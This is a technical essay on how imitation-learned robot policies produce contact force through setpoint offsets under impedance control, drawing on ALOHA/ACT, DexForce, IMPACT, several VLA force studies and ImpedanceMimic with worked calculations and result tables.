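*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALOHA, a two-armed robot system that costs less than $20,000. To demonstrate a task, a person moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy their joint angles. A position controller inside each follower motor drives its joint towards the angle of the matching leader joint. The system records both pairs of arms 50 times a second.

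In free space, the leader and follower angles nearly match, but when an object stops the follower, the person can keep moving the leader. Suppose a follower joint stops at 30° while the leader's joint continues to 33°. If the motor acts like a spring with a stiffness of 50 N·m per radian, the 3° gap produces 2.6 N·m of torque, or a push of about 9 N at 0.3 m from the joint.

Zhao and colleagues therefore train the policy to reproduce the leader's joint positions, because the difference between the two arms' positions determines the force. In this example, a policy trained on the follower's positions would learn to command 30°, where the joint already is, so the spring would not stretch and the arm would touch the object without pressing. Their method, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), trains a policy to predict a sequence of leader positions from camera images and the follower's joint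 angles, with no force reading. From about 10 minutes of demonstrations, it learned tasks such as slotting in a battery, with success rates of 80% to 90%.

*Beyond Implicit Force* (Wong, Liu and Dayoub, 2026) tested what happens without the gap. On a one-armed ALOHA, they trained ACT to predict either the leader's positions or the follower's future positions. They also trained versions of both that received joint torque estimated from motor currents. The table shows the success rates on the real robot, from 20 trials per policy for wiping and 10 for each of the other columns.

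| Positions the policy predicts | Torque input | Wiping a board | Inserting a plug | Pressing a vented bottle | Pressing a locked bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | No | 60% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Follower | No | 15% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Leader | Yes | 90% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Follower | Yes | 95% | 50% | 80% | 70% |

Without the gap between command and position or a torque reading, the robot tended to hover over the board instead of pressing on it. Torque readings restored contact even though the policy still predicted follower positions. In the demonstrations, low torque usually came before firm contact, when the arm's next positions were farther down. The policy may therefore have learned to keep lowering its target until the torque rose.

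The bottle test also shows how a copied command can go wrong on a stiffer object. A vented bottle collapses when the robot squashes it, so the robot should keep pushing. A locked bottle looks much the same but resists, and the robot should retreat. The ordinary leader-trained policy handled every vented bottle correctly but failed on every locked one. Wong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the vented case, where the demonstrator keeps pushing. They report success rates for this task but not forces, so the size of any excess force is unknown.

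### Adding a measured force to the target

Some demonstrations have no leader arm. In kinesthetic teaching, a person guides the robot itself by hand, and the recording contains only the positions it reached. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DexForce*, put the missing force back with sensors at the base of two fingers of a robot hand. They calculate each target as

x_target = x_observed + k_f f

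where f is the force the fingertip exerted on the object. With their k_f of 0.0045 metres per newton, a 2 N push puts the target 9 mm beyond the observed position. The robot then replays the targets without the person in view, and the policy learns from the images and forces recorded during the replay.

Policies trained on these targets succeeded in 76% of trials on average across six tasks of 30 trials each. Policies trained on the observed positions almost never succeeded. In most tasks, the robot's fingers reached the object but did not push on it.

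An ideal spring would reproduce the recorded force exactly if k_f were 1 divided by the controller stiffness. DexForce's controller stiffness of 310, taken in newtons per metre, gives a k_f of 0.0032. Chen and colleagues chose a value by hand that is 1.4 times as large, so a finger held at its recorded position would press with 2.8 N where the person had pressed with 2 N. The extra force may make up for friction or soft contact, which the formula leaves out.

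When Chen and colleagues varied k_f, every task tolerated a range of values, but too much or too little force caused failure. They went no higher than 0.025 as a precaution against large, unsafe movements, not in response to a measured accident. At that value, the same 2 N push would put the target 50 mm away and produce 15.5 N, a force calculated from the settings.

Policies whose targets included force still needed force feedback. When opening an earphone case, a policy that received only camera images often pushed the lid too hard and in the wrong direction. Adding force and torque readings to its inputs raised its successes from 1 to 17 in 30 trials.

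### When the copied gap no longer fits

Suppose a demonstrator presses on a rigid surface with 10 N. The recorded target lies 10 mm below the surface at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, and 33 mm below it at 300 N/m. The table shows the steady force if the policy later repeats the same absolute target on a surface 10 mm higher or lower, or on a robot with the other stiffness.

| Stiffness in recording → in use | Surface 10 mm lower | Surface unchanged | Surface 10 mm higher |
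|---|---|---|---|
| 300 → 300 N/m | 7 N | 10 N | 13 N |
| 1,000 → 1,000 N/m | 0 N | 10 N | 20 N |
| 1,000 → 300 N/m | 0 N | 3 N | 6 N |
| 300 → 1,000 N/m | 23 N | 33 N | 43 N |

If the stiffness stays the same, a 10 mm shift changes the force by 3 N on the soft controller and 10 N on the stiff one. A taller or harder object has the same effect as a higher surface. Replacing the foam pad from the first worked example with steel, for instance, raises the point where the hand stops by 10 mm.

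A policy with cameras might detect the change and move its target, but errors of this size are easy to make because ALOHA's follower arms are accurate only to 5–8 mm. Commanding steps from the measured position avoids part of the problem, because the resulting force does not depend on the surface's height, though it still changes with the stiffness.

A mismatch in stiffness is easy to correct when both values are known. Bronars and colleagues used the conversion to study how controller settings affect imitation learning. They first recorded simulated demonstrations as joint torques, 500 times a second, then calculated the position targets that would produce the same torques with each controller:

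q_target = q + (τ + k_d q̇) / k_p

Here q is the joint angle, q̇ is its velocity, τ is the recorded torque, and k_p and k_d are the joint's stiffness and damping. A motionless joint pushing with 5 N·m has a target 0.05 radians ahead of it if the stiffness is 100 N·m per radian, and 0.2 radians ahead if the stiffness is 25. When the researchers replayed the converted targets at 50 commands a second, over 90% of the replays still completed the task.

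The datasets contained nearly identical movements but different targets. Policies trained on them succeeded most often with soft, heavily damped controllers, across several simulated tasks and types of neural network. One likely reason is that a soft controller turns errors in the policy's output into smaller forces. The demonstrated push is also easier to distinguish from noise, because the same force requires a larger offset between the commanded and actual positions.

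In a box-pushing study that included 1,297 trials, Bronars and colleagues found that the soft controller settings that suited imitation learning did not make operators less efficient at recording demonstrations.

Existing datasets often lack the information needed for the conversion. Bronars and colleagues examined DROID and several datasets in Open X-Embodiment, two large collections of robot demonstrations, and found that the controller's stiffness and damping were rarely reported. The arms followed their commands closely, which suggests stiff controllers. A policy trained on such data would tend to press too lightly with a softer controller and too hard with an even stiffer one.

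If the stiffness is known, an engineer can calculate the largest force in the demonstrations and limit the controller to that force. In the example above, a 10 N limit would reduce every higher value in the table to 10 N without affecting the original task. With a limit in millimetres, the permitted force depends on the stiffness. Reference clipping at 10 mm permits the demonstrated 10 N at 1,000 N/m but only 3 N at 300 N/m.

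### Lifting an object of a different weight

Lifting also depends on setpoint error. An impedance-controlled arm that compensates only for its own weight sags under a load, so the policy has to place its target above where the hand should be. In *IMPACT*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on demonstrations of a Franka arm picking up and placing a 2.5 kg dumbbell, then tested them on that dumbbell and on a 5 kg one.

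At the published controller stiffness of 400 N/m, holding 2.5 kg requires a gap of 61 mm between the commanded and actual positions, and holding 5 kg requires 123 mm. A policy that used the 61 mm gap for both weights would hold the 5 kg dumbbell about 61 mm too low. The comparison policies were diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually refining random numbers.

| Method | Weight in training | Success with 2.5 kg | Success with 5 kg |
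|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 2.5 kg | 18 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Diffusion policy | 2.5 and 5 kg | 9 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| IMPACT | 2.5 kg | 22 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

Adding demonstrations with the heavier dumbbell helped a little with that weight but halved the success rate with the lighter one. In simulation, demonstrations with hammers of 0.1 to 8 kg helped more, although success still fell at the highest weights.

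In IMPACT, the policy plans the movement and the controller supplies the force that supports the load. The controller estimates the external force by comparing the measured joint torques with those expected from the arm's own motion. A small model learns during operation to predict the slowly changing part of that force, and the controller adds a matching force to the spring force. The target can then stay close to the hand's intended position. When the arm picks up a familiar load, the controller can compensate immediately.

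This removes the need for a large setpoint error, but the arm still exerts the force that holds up the dumbbell. If the 2.5 kg dumbbell slipped from the gripper, the arm would initially push upward with about 25 N under either method. Reference clipping would limit only the spring force.

The compensation could also cause a form of windup. If the target lies inside a rigid table and the model treats the table's resistance as a load to cancel, the controller pushes harder, the table resists more, and the estimated load rises again. The published equations limit the growth of the filtered estimate to 20 N per second but do not cap its total. The dumbbell results cover success but not contact force, so they do not show whether this happens in practice.

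### Contact forces of vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action (VLA) models map camera images and written instructions to robot actions, usually after training on large sets of demonstrations. *TaF-VLA* (2026) calls standard VLA models "force-blind", partly because their datasets rarely include instructions such as "make a gentle press". The term describes their inputs better than their outputs, because a model trained on actions recorded from a leader arm can still learn to apply force through the setpoint without measuring how hard it is pressing.

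Few papers report the resulting force. In *FAVLA* (2026), a VLA model that used only vision completed two contact tasks in 63.3% and 50.0% of trials, with peak contact forces of 12.5 and 12.8 N. Training the model to predict future forces improved success but did not reduce the contact force. When the model also used fast force readings to correct its movements, the peaks fell to 12.0 and 10.1 N, a clear reduction only in the second task.

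*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) uses a vision-language model to choose the controller's stiffness and damping about every half second. In its simulated tasks, a trial ends in failure after three consecutive force readings above 30 N. An impact is much shorter than half a second, so the new settings can affect sustained pressing but not the initial impact.

Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *PAC-ACT* that policies that copy demonstrations can far exceed such limits. They started with an ACT policy trained only by imitation and improved it with reinforcement learning. In a simulated contour-following task, the further training cut the share of force readings above 60 N by a factor of 46. The original policy therefore exceeded 60 N at least sometimes, although its training had never rewarded high force.

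These figures are not a reliable ranking of the systems. *ForceBench* (2026), a simulated test for policies that use force readings, notes that differences in tasks, demonstrations and controller settings make direct comparison difficult. The figures also depend on how researchers average the force. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes one measure that averages over the whole trial and another that averages only over the time in contact. A robot that is in contact for a quarter of a trial, pressing with 20 N, averages 5 N on the first measure and 20 N on the second.

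### Copying a recorded motion

Humanoid robots and simulated bodies often learn by copying recorded human motion. The recording gives the joint angles, but the same motion can involve different contact forces. For example, a person standing still can shift weight from one foot to the other with almost no visible movement. In *ImpedanceMimic*, Jammot and Özdil (2026) trained simulated bodies to reproduce both the motion and the forces people exerted on the ground, as measured by force plates.

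Each joint has a spring and damper like those described earlier. The policy adds an offset of up to α = 0.5 radians to the recorded joint angle, and the controller pulls the joint towards the result. If the joint is exactly where the recording says it should be and moving at the recorded speed, only the offset produces torque. The most it can produce is αk_p. To reproduce the recorded force without departing from the recorded pose, the stiffness must therefore satisfy

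k_p ≥ τ_max / α

where τ_max is the largest torque that the reference motion and its contact force require. Below this bound, the policy can get more torque only by letting the joint fall behind the recording, so it has to give up accuracy in either motion or force.

#### Where 32 N·m per radian comes from

Jammot and Özdil first checked the bound on a simulated hinged rod that presses its tip against the floor. The rod is 0.2 m long and weighs 1.5 kg, and the largest force it should apply is six times its weight, or 88 N. The rod's weight supplies about 7 N of that at the tip, leaving 81 N for the motor. At the rod's angle on contact, the lever arm is 0.196 m, so the motor needs 81 × 0.196 = 15.9 N·m. Dividing by 0.5 radians gives a stiffness of 31.7, which the paper rounds to 32 N·m per radian. This value is specific to this rod and force limit and is not a recommended stiffness for robots.

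With a fixed stiffness of 8, the offset could produce only 4 N·m, enough for a contact force of about 28 N. The force error in simulation was 37 N. It fell to about 1 N once the stiffness reached 48, while the error in the rod's angle stayed between 9° and 13°. The soft controller kept the pose about as well as the stiff one but failed to produce the required force.

A second policy could also change the stiffness, to between 0.37 and 2.7 times its starting value. It stiffened the joint during contact, which kept the force error at or below 1.1 N with a starting stiffness as low as 16. With a starting stiffness of 8, it could raise the stiffness only to 22, which is below the bound, and the force error rose to 12 N.

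#### Fixed and learned stiffness in a whole body

Jammot and Özdil then trained policies on recordings of 129 people walking, running, standing, jumping and making other movements. They rewarded the policies for matching both the recorded motion and the measured ground forces. The table shows the results on recordings left out of training. A correlation of 1 would mean the simulated force rose and fell exactly in step with the measured one.

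| Controller | Joint-angle error | Vertical-force correlation | Sideways-force correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stiffness | 2.91° | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Fixed stiffness, doubled | 2.53° | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Learned stiffness | 2.28° | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Doubling the fixed stiffness improved the pose but not the forces, so meeting the bound is necessary but not sufficient. When both feet are on the ground, the legs share the load like two springs side by side. A policy with fixed stiffness can shift the load only through the same offsets it needs to hold the pose, while a policy with learned stiffness can stiffen the loaded leg. High stiffness also requires more damping, and too much damping makes a light, swinging foot unstable in the simulator.

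The learned-stiffness policy also controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid without retraining. It completed 82.1% of the recorded motion on average before falling, compared with 56.9% for fixed stiffness. All these results come from simulation, which left out effects such as motor friction.

The forces depended on the reward as well as the controller. When the researchers removed the reward for matching ground forces, every type of policy followed the joint angles more closely but reproduced the vertical forces less accurately. Rewarding only pose does not train a policy to yield when something gets in the way. Margolis and colleagues also traced a policy's compliance to its training rather than to the controller's stiffness.

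#### Useful force and excess force

The bound requires αk_p to be large enough for the hardest push in the recording. The same product determines how hard the policy can push when no force is wanted. At 32 N·m per radian, the rod can press with the intended 88 N, but it can press equally hard on an unexpected object at the same angle. At 48 N·m per radian, where the force error was about 1 N, it can press with 130 N.

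An obstacle can increase the total further. If it stops the rod 0.2 radians short of the recorded angle, the spring adds 6.4 N·m at the lower stiffness, or about 33 N at the tip. The 0.5-radian limit applies to the policy's offset, not to this difference, which grows as the recorded angle advances while the joint is blocked.

A policy that learns stiffness can reserve high force for when the motion needs it. In walking, the simulated ankle's stiffness rose from 0.6 times its nominal value when the heel landed to 1.5 times when the foot pushed off. But the policy is allowed to raise the stiffness to 3.5 times nominal at any moment. At that stiffness, the offset at the reference body's knee could produce a torque command of about 700 N·m, so the motor's limit of 300 N·m sets the actual maximum.

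The same conflict arises with robot arms. For FORGE's snap-fit buckle, any force ceiling λk_p high enough to close the buckle would also have let the arm press with 15 N while the halves were still misaligned.
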